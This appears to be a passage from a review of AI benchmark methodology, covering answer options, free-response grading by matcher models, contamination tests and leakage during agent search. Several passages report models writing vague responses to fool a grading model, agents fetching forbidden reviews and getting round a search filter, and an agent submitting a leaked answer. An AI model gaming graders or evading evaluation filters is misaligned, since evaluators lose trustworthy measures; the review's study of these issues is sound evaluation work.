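More recent comparisons have also found large gaps. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions, and mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. With four options per question, that gives an *E* of about 0.19. Two models that Google had trained specially for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. On average, each developer's larger model beat its smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, so the usual format had made the small models look closer to the large ones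 than they were.

Some of that fall is probably unfair to the models. Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their samples, and a multiple-choice question can be too vague to answer without its options. A model that named a reasonable next step for a patient would be marked wrong if the answer key gave a different reasonable step. The grading itself seems sound, since an independent expert who checked 50 of the verdicts agreed with 49.

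*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) comes closer to testing an agent, because the systems had to retrieve recent news. Six chatbots answered the same 150 questions with five answer options and with none. Scores were higher with options, by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini. Blind guessing would explain part of each gap, and a larger part for weaker systems, because they have more answers to guess. The smaller gaps for the stronger systems fit the idea that systems that retrieve well depend less on the options, but 150 questions are too few to establish this.

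### Grading without options

Free response brings back the marking problem that multiple choice was meant to avoid. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second language model marks the answers without needing subject knowledge.

1. People go through the benchmark and keep only the questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have a single correct answer.
2. The model under test receives the question alone and writes a response.
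3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and the reference answer, which is the key from the original item.
4. The matcher decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer, and the score is the share of responses that match.

In the entropy question from MMLU-Pro, for example, the reference answer is 0. A matcher only has to compare the response "2.89 joules per kelvin" with 0 to mark it wrong. Without the reference answer, the matcher would have to solve the thermodynamics problem itself and might make the same mistake as the model it was marking.

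To find out how well this works, Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading with a trusted one. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck:

π = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark responses correct. If both graders mark half of the responses correct, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. A π of 0.26 then means they agree on 63% of the responses, and a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5%.

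The first comparison used competition mathematics, where a program can check free responses reliably. It produced these results:

| Way of grading | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
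| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

About 85% of the disagreements over ordinary multiple choice occurred when the model picked the right option but got the free response wrong. In the fourth row, judging the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the π of 0.43 means that the two methods often marked different answers correct, so a similar average can include many wrong individual marks.

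No program can check the answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so people graded 800 responses on each benchmark. They used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

Accuracy on the filtered version of GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across models when the answer options were removed. The best model that Chandak and colleagues tested in mid-2025 scored 60% without them. This version has only 126 questions, so the standard error on that score is more than four points, but a 20-point drop is much too large to be noise. The result is better evidence than the drop in the medical study because the filter had removed questions that people judged unanswerable without options.

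The models' ranking also changed. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell a long way. On MMLU-Pro, so did Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. Several small commercial models moved up, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the makers of these small models had tuned them for conversation, which calls for free responses.

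Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice because the models wrote shorter responses without options. When given options, they typically solved the question first. If their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or checked the options one by one. These second attempts help explain why *E* is so high for models that reason at length.

One limit of the method is that filtering removed more than half of the questions overall, although Diamond lost only about a third. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics. Many research questions also have several good answers, and a matcher with a single reference answer will mark most of them wrong. Finally, matching doesn't rule out that the model recalled the answer.

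A model might also fool the matcher with a vague response or one that contains several answers, which Chandak and colleagues did not test. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested this on GPQA Diamond by telling two models to write such responses and to put fooling the matcher ahead of being accurate. The matchers still rated these responses as less correct, but gave them much higher scores on a sliding scale than when choosing between right and wrong. A benchmark that uses matching should therefore mark responses only as right or wrong.

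### Evidence that models still use the question

A model that can answer from the options alone does not necessarily do so when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have opposite answers. The answer might be "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right, so it will score 50% whatever cues the options contain.

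Balepur and Rudinger built the pairs from existing questions in six commonsense datasets. They looked for pairs in which each question's correct answer meant nearly the same as one of the other question's wrong answers, so both options were likely to be plausible for both questions. They then used a matching algorithm to select as many of these pairs as possible without using any question twice, which produced a contrast set of 820 questions.

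The order of the twelve models hardly changed on this set, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Only three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models changed places. A model that owed its high rank to cues in the options should have dropped down the ranking, so Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the twelve was a "choices-only cheater".

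The finding is good evidence that these models use the question, but it has limits. The ranking would also stay the same if every model gained about equally from the options. The models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common, and the questions test everyday knowledge. Most importantly, the contrast set catches only a model that ignores the stem. A model can still get full marks by using the stem to rule out one of two options, or by calculating a wrong value and picking the nearest option. The finding is therefore compatible with the large gains that Raman and colleagues measured.

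A second piece of counter-evidence comes from a 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, which ran twelve models on three benchmarks with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer only slightly raised its accuracy when it saw just the options.

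This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were much better than others at using the options alone. But they compared different models, which differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Balepur and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning, which is a better test of what reasoning adds. Some of the advantage that Raman and colleagues found may therefore come from training.

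Balepur and colleagues also read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning on ARC items and classified the strategies in them. Some were clearly shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the model recalled facts about the options, rejected ones that were false whatever the question was, noticed what several had in common or guessed the missing question. When the model guessed a question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

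Written reasoning does not always accurately show how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed some basic checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. The team also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. Still, the results make it hard to treat choices-only accuracy as a direct measure of cheating.

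Balepur and colleagues applied the same idea to whole benchmarks in *BenchMarker*. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options alone, without guessing the original question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition. Removing the items with shortcuts from all twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

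Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-response performance if the model finished its reasoning before it saw the options and then had to reply with a single letter. It is a less reliable proxy when the model can reason with the options in view, which is how independent evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond.

Separating the two steps is harder with reasoning models, because most of them reason before every reply and can therefore reason again once they see the options. Qwen3 is an exception, since researchers can switch off its reasoning for the second step. An agent's scaffold could do something similar by withholding the options until the agent has submitted a written answer, and recording both that answer and the letter it then chooses.

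### Repairing the questions

Some bad items are easy to fix. In one from ARC, the question is which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, and picking the odd one out no longer worked. To avoid this problem, writers of school exams have a rule that the options should be similar in kind.

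Repairing a whole benchmark is harder. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues wanted the questions in *MicroVQA* (2025) to be answerable only by looking at microscope images. Twelve biologists wrote more than a thousand questions with long free-form answers, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and a language model converted them to multiple choice. GPT-4o scored 93% on the first versions without seeing the images. Many of the wrong options were easy to reject because they contradicted general biology or were much vaguer than the correct answer.

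The team repaired the items in two stages. First, a physician trained in writing medical exams led the conversion of 50 questions by hand, which the team used to tune the instructions for converting the rest. This made the items better formed, but models still scored around 80% with the images and could still solve many items from the wording.

The second stage used RefineBot, a loop of language models. One model answers an item and describes the strategy it used. It might report that the question is about processes inside a virus and that one distractor names a process on the surface. Another model then rewrites the item to defeat that strategy, perhaps with distractors that all name processes inside a virus. A third checks that the meaning of the question and key hasn't changed. The loop repeats until the first model gets the item wrong, the rewrite fails the check, or the attempts run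 out. Finally, the biologists reviewed the items and corrected about 12% of them.

RefineBot reduced the accuracy of seven models by 35% to 41% in relative terms. GPT-4o fell from 79.7% to 46.8%, and o1 from 81.6% to 52.8%. RefineBot keeps rewriting an item until a model fails it, so lower scores were almost guaranteed, although Burgess and colleagues take them as proof that the method works. A model can fail a rewritten item because the item now requires the image, or because one of the new distractors is arguably correct. Biologists scored 50.3% on the finished test, which the team attributes to their specialising in different areas.

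Using language models in the repair may also disadvantage those same models. GPT-4o, which performed every role in RefineBot, had the largest relative drop. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also used and lost 37.1% of its accuracy, slightly less than Pixtral Large, which was not used.

*BenchMarker* shows more clearly what can go wrong with machine-written distractors. It uses language models to check items against 19 rules from the literature on writing exams. Balepur and colleagues found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the correct answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change".

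Ten models averaged 63% accuracy on MMLU-Pro and 79% on MMLU. Items like that one must explain some of the difference, so the lower score on MMLU-Pro can't be attributed entirely to a greater demand for reasoning. The exact percentages of faulty items are uncertain because the models that checked them agreed only moderately with people.

Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct faults in TruthfulQA items, giving it a list of the rules each item broke. The share of items that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new fault.

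Deleting weak items is simpler than rewriting them, and Ovcharov tried it on the 11,990 questions in the Ukrainian examination bank. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each question eight times, in random orders and without the stem, and deleted every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the stems, below the 25% expected by chance.

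However, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 49.3%. Ovcharov looked for signs that they had memorised the examination, which has been public since 2024, and found none that explained the result. The stronger models seem to have recognised correct statements of law that Haiku could not. A science benchmark whose options are complete factual claims might have the same weakness, and its makers would have to repeat the filtering with each new generation of models.

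Rewriting the distractors did not work either. It lowered choices-only accuracy to 16.8%, so far below chance that a test-taker could raise their score by avoiding the option that looked most plausible.

LEXam was the only set of questions on which Ovcharov found no leakage. It is a collection of law exams with options such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the stem. When the stem is hidden, these options contain nothing to recognise. But a test-taker who sees the stem and knows that statement ii is false can still rule out every option that includes it.

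## Tests for memorised questions and leaked answers

A model that has seen a question before can answer it from memory, even if the answer options are improved or removed. An agent with a search tool may also find the answer online during the test.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways that test questions get into training text: copies of the benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice sets that developers add in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Some of this material paraphrases or translates the questions, so a search for the exact wording will miss it.

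### Looking for traces of a question

To check for text overlap, a researcher splits each question into runs of, say, eight consecutive words and counts how many occur in the training text. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training text, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and searched for the opening of each one. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs.

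This check flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. It flagged 66.7% of the philosophy questions, but there were only nine. A question can be on the web without any model having learnt it. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU accuracy. They calculated this, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

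Completion tests check whether a model has memorised a question. The tester gives the model the first words of the question and compares its continuation with the real one. If a model is given only "Which change let the enzyme keep" and continues with "the largest share of its 20 °C activity at 60 °C", it has very probably seen the enzyme question before. In a related test, the tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. A model should not be able to reproduce an invented wrong option just by knowing the science.

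Reddy and Karmakar hid an answer option from six models, which on average reproduced at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. When a word of the question was hidden instead, the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. They conclude that the models had memorised most of the questions. That conclusion is too strong, because a reader can often guess a missing word from its sentence, and wrong options tend to resemble each other. A fair baseline would be the models' success on newly written questions, not the near-zero success of picking words at random.

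One of the six results also looks like a scoring fault. DeepSeek R1 never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches. In a related experiment, it answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing and implausibly low for a strong model.

Even an exact completion does not prove that a model was trained on the question. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. A model may also fail to complete a question it has seen.

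A paraphrase test rewords a question without changing its content. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on the new version. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword about 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% on versions that described the key people or things indirectly, but GPT-4o gained nearly nine points on its own paraphrases. With so few questions, chance could explain much of these changes. Indirect descriptions also add a step that would make a question harder for anyone.

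### How many copies a model needs

In a controlled experiment, researchers know exactly what a model has seen because they choose its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

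They measured loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the real solution. They used the results without contamination to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of computing could reach. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test set had a loss below that estimate. Although the estimate depends on extrapolating a fitted curve to infinity, training on a single copy clearly lowered the loss.

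That trace did not help the models solve problems. With up to about ten copies, the share of correct answers stayed near the baseline, then jumped to its maximum at around 100 copies. The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers. This is much better evidence for the paraphrase test than the MMLU results are, because the cause of the high scores was known.

Heavily contaminated models could reproduce long solutions almost as well as short ones when tokens were chosen without randomness, but any randomness made long solutions far harder to reproduce. For the largest model, trained on 316 copies, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

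A simplified version of Schaeffer and colleagues' formula shows why length matters. If a model has a probability *e* of departing from the memorised text at each token, it reproduces a solution of *T* tokens with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup>. When *e* is 1%, it reproduces 86% of 15-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. In the full formula, the risk can shrink as the solution goes on, which is how a heavily contaminated model recites long texts.

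A one-letter answer is the worst case, because *T* is 1 and there is almost nothing to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice test typically requires a model only to rate the correct option above a few others. A model that remembers too little to reproduce a solution might therefore still remember enough to pick the right option. They did not test this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

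It is also uncertain how far these results extend to the models behind scientific agents. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Further training on fresh text reduced this gain, and did so sooner in the 93-million-parameter models than in the smallest ones.

### Answers on the open web

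An agent that can search can find leaked answers without having memorised them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged every page that three Perplexity search agents retrieved during tests and looked for copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents found the questions together with their answers in about 3.4% of cases on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 expert-level questions), 1.9% to 4.2% of runs on GPQA, and about 1% on SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions). In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

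Questions with leaked answers might be easier than the others, so the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Averaged over a whole benchmark, the drop is about half a point, which is enough to reorder closely ranked agents but not to explain a high score.

GPQA scores hardly changed whether the agents had full search, restricted search or none, presumably because the models could already answer most of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, limiting searches to pages older than the benchmark lowered scores, so other sites may leak answers too. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's previews.

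*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConHarness, a scaffold that controls what an agent can find while answering a medical question that a Cochrane review has already settled. Cochrane reviews combine the available studies on a treatment, and doctors regard them as the gold standard. An agent on the open web can look up the review, so SciConHarness removes search results that come from Cochrane's own sites, have titles matching the review, or were published after it. It also blocks any page that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

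Jung and colleagues tested the systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. They split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, combines how much of the answer the review supports with how much of the review's conclusion the answer covers. Filtering lowered every system's score, by 0.020 to 0.172.

| System | No search | Open web | Filtered web |
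|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from searching the open web and lost nearly all of that gain when the filter was on. Leakage is the most likely explanation, since the logs show that agents fetched the reviews even when the team told them not to. But the filter probably removes some legitimate evidence too, because many medical papers mention Cochrane. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, about 7% of those the filter had removed were harmless. Leakage also can't explain why GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with filtered search than with no search.

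Newer models do better under the filter, with GPT-6.1 Sol reaching 0.411, but they may also be better at getting round it. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a review's identification number from memory and used it to fetch the text from a medical database. Jung and colleagues have since closed that route, but they say leakage can never be fully eliminated on the open web.

The safer approach is to test agents offline, as *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) does. Its agents work with the files supplied, because with internet access they could look up published solutions instead of solving the problems. However, such a test can't measure how well an agent searches.

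### Replacing the key

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposes a test for memorisation that needs no access to training text. It replaces the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. In the enzyme question, this phrase would replace "disulfide bridge", so a model that had memorised that answer would no longer find it on the list and would have to reject the other three options. But if the new option keeps the old position, a model that had memorised the letter B would still get the mark.

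They tested 16 models this way on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, with individual losses ranging from 10% to 93%. These are relative losses, so a fall from 84% to 58% counts as 31%. The table gives accuracy for five of the models on the English versions.

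| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, key replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, key replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (70 billion parameters) | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues took the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of contamination. But the models also lost half their accuracy on the private exam, whose questions they could not have memorised, so most of the loss must have another cause. The exams differ in subject and level too, which could explain why the loss on MMLU was larger.

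The translated versions do not point to contamination either. If models had memorised the original wording, their scores should drop more in the original language than in translation. The 2025 paper reports this pattern, but its averages show larger drops in translation, by less than two points on each exam.

The follow-up in IEEE Access, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), is more cautious. It describes the differences between languages as minimal and the contamination of public benchmarks as partial. When questions were in their original format, models did slightly better on the private exam than on MMLU, which suggests that difficulty affected their scores more than exposure did. Models with reasoning training had substantially smaller losses, but model size was a poor predictor of those losses.

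In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with medical exam questions. They replaced the correct answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. All six models scored lower on these than on the original versions. DeepSeek R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

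### Objections to the new option

The clinician's check matters because removing the key does not always make "none of the others" correct. In the enzyme question, once the disulfide bridge is gone, removing the calcium-binding site has the largest share of the options left, and a careful reader could choose it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives a mathematical example from MMLU-Pro in which the key, "1:04", and another option, "15:60", are the same ratio. Sánchez Salido and colleagues present their method as fully automatic, so some of their questions may have had a defensible answer that counted as wrong.

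Faulty questions can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, since models also did worse on the 68 questions that the clinician had approved. Models may also avoid the phrase. When it replaced the correct answer on MMLU, six of the 16 models scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so they must have been avoiding it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the models had learnt from exams that the phrase is rarely correct.

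Small changes of wording also affect scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic questions on which the last of five options was always correct. The model scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above". The arithmetic was the same, so neither score can be a clean measure of reasoning or memory. GPT-3.5 is only one old model, but it was also among those whose scores fell most in the Spanish team's experiment.

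A "none of the above" option may also demand a different skill. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the least bad one, which fails when none of them is right. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the MMLU scores of 28 models fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The drop was 14.6% in mathematical reasoning and 48.1% in business ethics.

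Memorisation does not predict that difference, because Reddy and Karmakar's web search found more leaked questions in science and mathematics than in the humanities. A difference in skill fits better, since a test-taker can check whether a calculated number is among the options, but in ethics has to judge whether a fairly good answer is good enough.

One control that makes the technique more informative is to use the phrase as a wrong option too, as Raman and colleagues did. *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will develop, applied this control to the model Mistral Nemo. The model chose the phrase 73% to 86% of the time when it was correct and only 4% to 11% when it was wrong, so it was not just defaulting to the phrase when it failed to find the answer. Without this control, reasoning models' smaller drops in accuracy are hard to interpret, because these models may be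 treating the phrase as a sign of a trick question.

Researchers can also read the explanations models give for their answers. In *RealFin* (2026), a finance benchmark, several models correctly chose "none of the above" more than 85% of the time but gave the right reason only 8% to 30% of the time. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had derived its answers, because it can reach them by elimination alone.

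### Variants and repeated attempts

Varying a question can expose a memorised answer that no longer fits, and repeating it can expose lucky guesses. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, uses both methods. Its 544 prompts are tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original prompt and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

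Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The fall is also poor evidence of memorisation, because the team wrote new prompts and kept only originals that at least one of five models had failed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam adds a way of scoring that could apply to science questions, where a researcher who relies on an agent needs it to be right every time.

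For a science benchmark, the variants would have to change the answer as well as the wording. If a new version of the enzyme question asked which change kept the *smallest* share, a model that had memorised the original would tend to answer B again. A model that had read the table would answer D, but so would one that remembered the whole table.

### New questions about known facts

A model can pass all of these checks and still be recalling the answer. The checks test whether the model has memorised the item, but a newly written question often asks for a fact that has been in textbooks for years. Some questions can only be answered from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an MMLU item about the meaning of a term, which nobody could work out from the question without having seen the term before.

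Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, tested five recent models in English and Turkish on 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book and 50 unpublished questions they wrote themselves. Overall accuracy was 97.7%. The models scored 1.4 percentage points lower on the new questions, which was within the margin the team had set in advance for treating the results as equivalent.

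This is good evidence that the models did not need to have seen the questions, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a gap. It is much weaker evidence of reasoning, because medical genetics has a large body of settled rules and facts, and a new question about a well-known syndrome still has a well-known answer. On each of the five questions that produced two or more errors, all the wrong responses were the same option. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues think the models may share learnt associations or training data, but note that their comparison can't identify the mechanism.

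Restricting a test to recent findings only partly rules out recall. Jung and colleagues used reviews published after the models' training data ended, yet GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without search, almost as much as it scored with access to the open web. It must have drawn on older studies, earlier versions of the reviews or general medical knowledge. To find out how much of that score came from inference rather than recall, researchers have to control what the agent can recognise, for instance by hiding gene names, or change the evidence itself.

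## Experiments that change the data given to an agent

Giving an agent a dataset and asking what the data show can discourage it from answering from memory. BAISBench, which Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, has 193 multiple-choice questions from 41 published studies of single cells. Each study's data are a large table showing how active each gene was in each cell. The agent receives the table and a short description of the study, writes code to analyse the data, and chooses an answer.

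But the correct answers come from published papers, so they may already be in a model's training data. The wrong options can also make the answer easy to guess. One example question in Luo and colleagues' preprint is which gene is associated with immature matrix fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, in the newborn lung. The correct answer is HES1, and the other three options are standard markers of other cells: SFTPB for the lung lining, CDH5 for blood vessels and PTPRC for the immune system. Anyone who knows these markers can rule them out and choose HES1 without opening the data file.

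### Taking the data away

The simplest check is a no-data baseline, an agent's accuracy on the same questions when researchers withhold the files. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) includes one. Its tasks come from published papers in six fields. The agent has to state a hypothesis that the data support, and a grading model then scores from 0 to 100 how closely it matches the known hypothesis.

| Model | Score without the data | Score with the data |
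|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 (preview version) | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.5 | 12.1 |

Llama 3 did almost as well from a description of the dataset as from the dataset itself. GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it refused to guess, so its score doesn't show how much it could have recalled.

GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench questions correctly without the data, according to *HeurekaBench* (2026). Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy without data stayed well above chance. They attribute this largely to the prompt, which in those runs omitted the instruction to derive the answer from the data. When they restored the instruction and paired each question with a dataset from an unrelated study, accuracy dropped substantially, and the agents often reported that they had too little information. Luo and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes agents rely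 on the data.

That conclusion is too strong. An agent given a question about tendons and a file of brain cell data can notice the mismatch and decline to answer, but it might still answer from memory whenever the file looks right.

Both checks also compare averages, which only loosely limit how many answers the agent could have derived from the data. Suppose an agent gets 95% of questions right with the data and 83% without. At least 12% of its answers were right only when it had the data. It may have recalled all the other correct answers, or it may have worked them out from the data even though it also knew them, so the share it derived from the data could be as high as 95%.

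### The option to decline

BixBench, a benchmark built from completed analyses in computational biology, gives agents two multiple-choice scores, one with an option to decline ("insufficient information") and one without. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* and use it to test their own agent. The agent analyses the data and writes a free response, which a judge model compares with an expert's answer. For the multiple-choice scores, a second model picks the option that best fits the response.

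Their agent scored 48.8% in free response, 55.1% in multiple choice with the option to decline, and 64.4% without that option. In earlier tests, removing the option to decline also raised scores, from 21% to 33% for GPT-4o and from 25% to 40% for a Claude model. The agent's score rose from 48.8% to 64.4% when a second model, which had seen neither the data nor the agent's code, matched the agent's responses to the options, so the increase does not reflect better analysis.

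Weidener and colleagues doubt that the option to decline measures scientific competence. Declining is often right in research, but a model that declines whenever a task looks hard may just be averse to risk. The BixBench paper had found that leading models did little better than random guessing when they could decline. Removing the option, however, encourages agents to guess or to rely on what they already know, so Weidener and colleagues treat free response as the main test.

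The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* argues that declining to draw a conclusion is a skill. It proposes tests in which the files open and the code runs, but the data cannot support the conclusion. In one test, all the patient samples went through the sequencing machine in one batch and all the healthy samples in another, so any difference between them might come from the machine. An agent passes only if it notices the problem and declines to draw the conclusion.

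These positions are compatible, because declining to answer shows competence when the data are inadequate and excessive caution when they are adequate. Examiners therefore have to know whether the data are adequate. BixBench's questions come from completed analyses, which suggests that the data normally are. One exception is a question that asks for an average over "all 5 trees" (evolutionary trees) but comes with more than five tree files and no rule for choosing among them. An agent that called the information insufficient would have a good argument but get no credit.

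### Editing the evidence

A better test gives an agent the same question with adequate data and with inadequate data. Zhang and Li did this for individual BAISBench questions, and added a version in which the data support a different answer. They proved that a single run cannot show that an answer depends on the data, so the comparison is necessary.

Zhang and Li found that a single calculation on the supplied data could settle only 22 of the 193 questions. For four of those, the data did not support the benchmark's answer. In one case, the gene was missing from the files. An agent that remembered the paper could have been marked correct, but one that relied on the data would have had no basis for choosing the benchmark's answer. Zhang and Li dropped these four questions and kept the other 18, which came from 13 studies.

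For each question, they chose in advance a reference statistic, a calculation that identifies the option the data support. They then edited the data in three ways and recalculated the statistic on every file to check that each edit had worked.

| Version of the data | Typical edit | Result of the reference statistic | Response expected from an agent that uses the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unchanged | Shuffle the order of cells and genes, and rename the donors | The original option | The same answer |
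| Evidence withdrawn | Delete the gene in question, or remove the group needed for a comparison | No option | A different answer, or a report that the data cannot decide |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of two genes, or remove many cells of one type | A specific other option | That other option |

An edit can leave traces in a file. During development, one agent discovered a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed such traces and any precomputed summaries.

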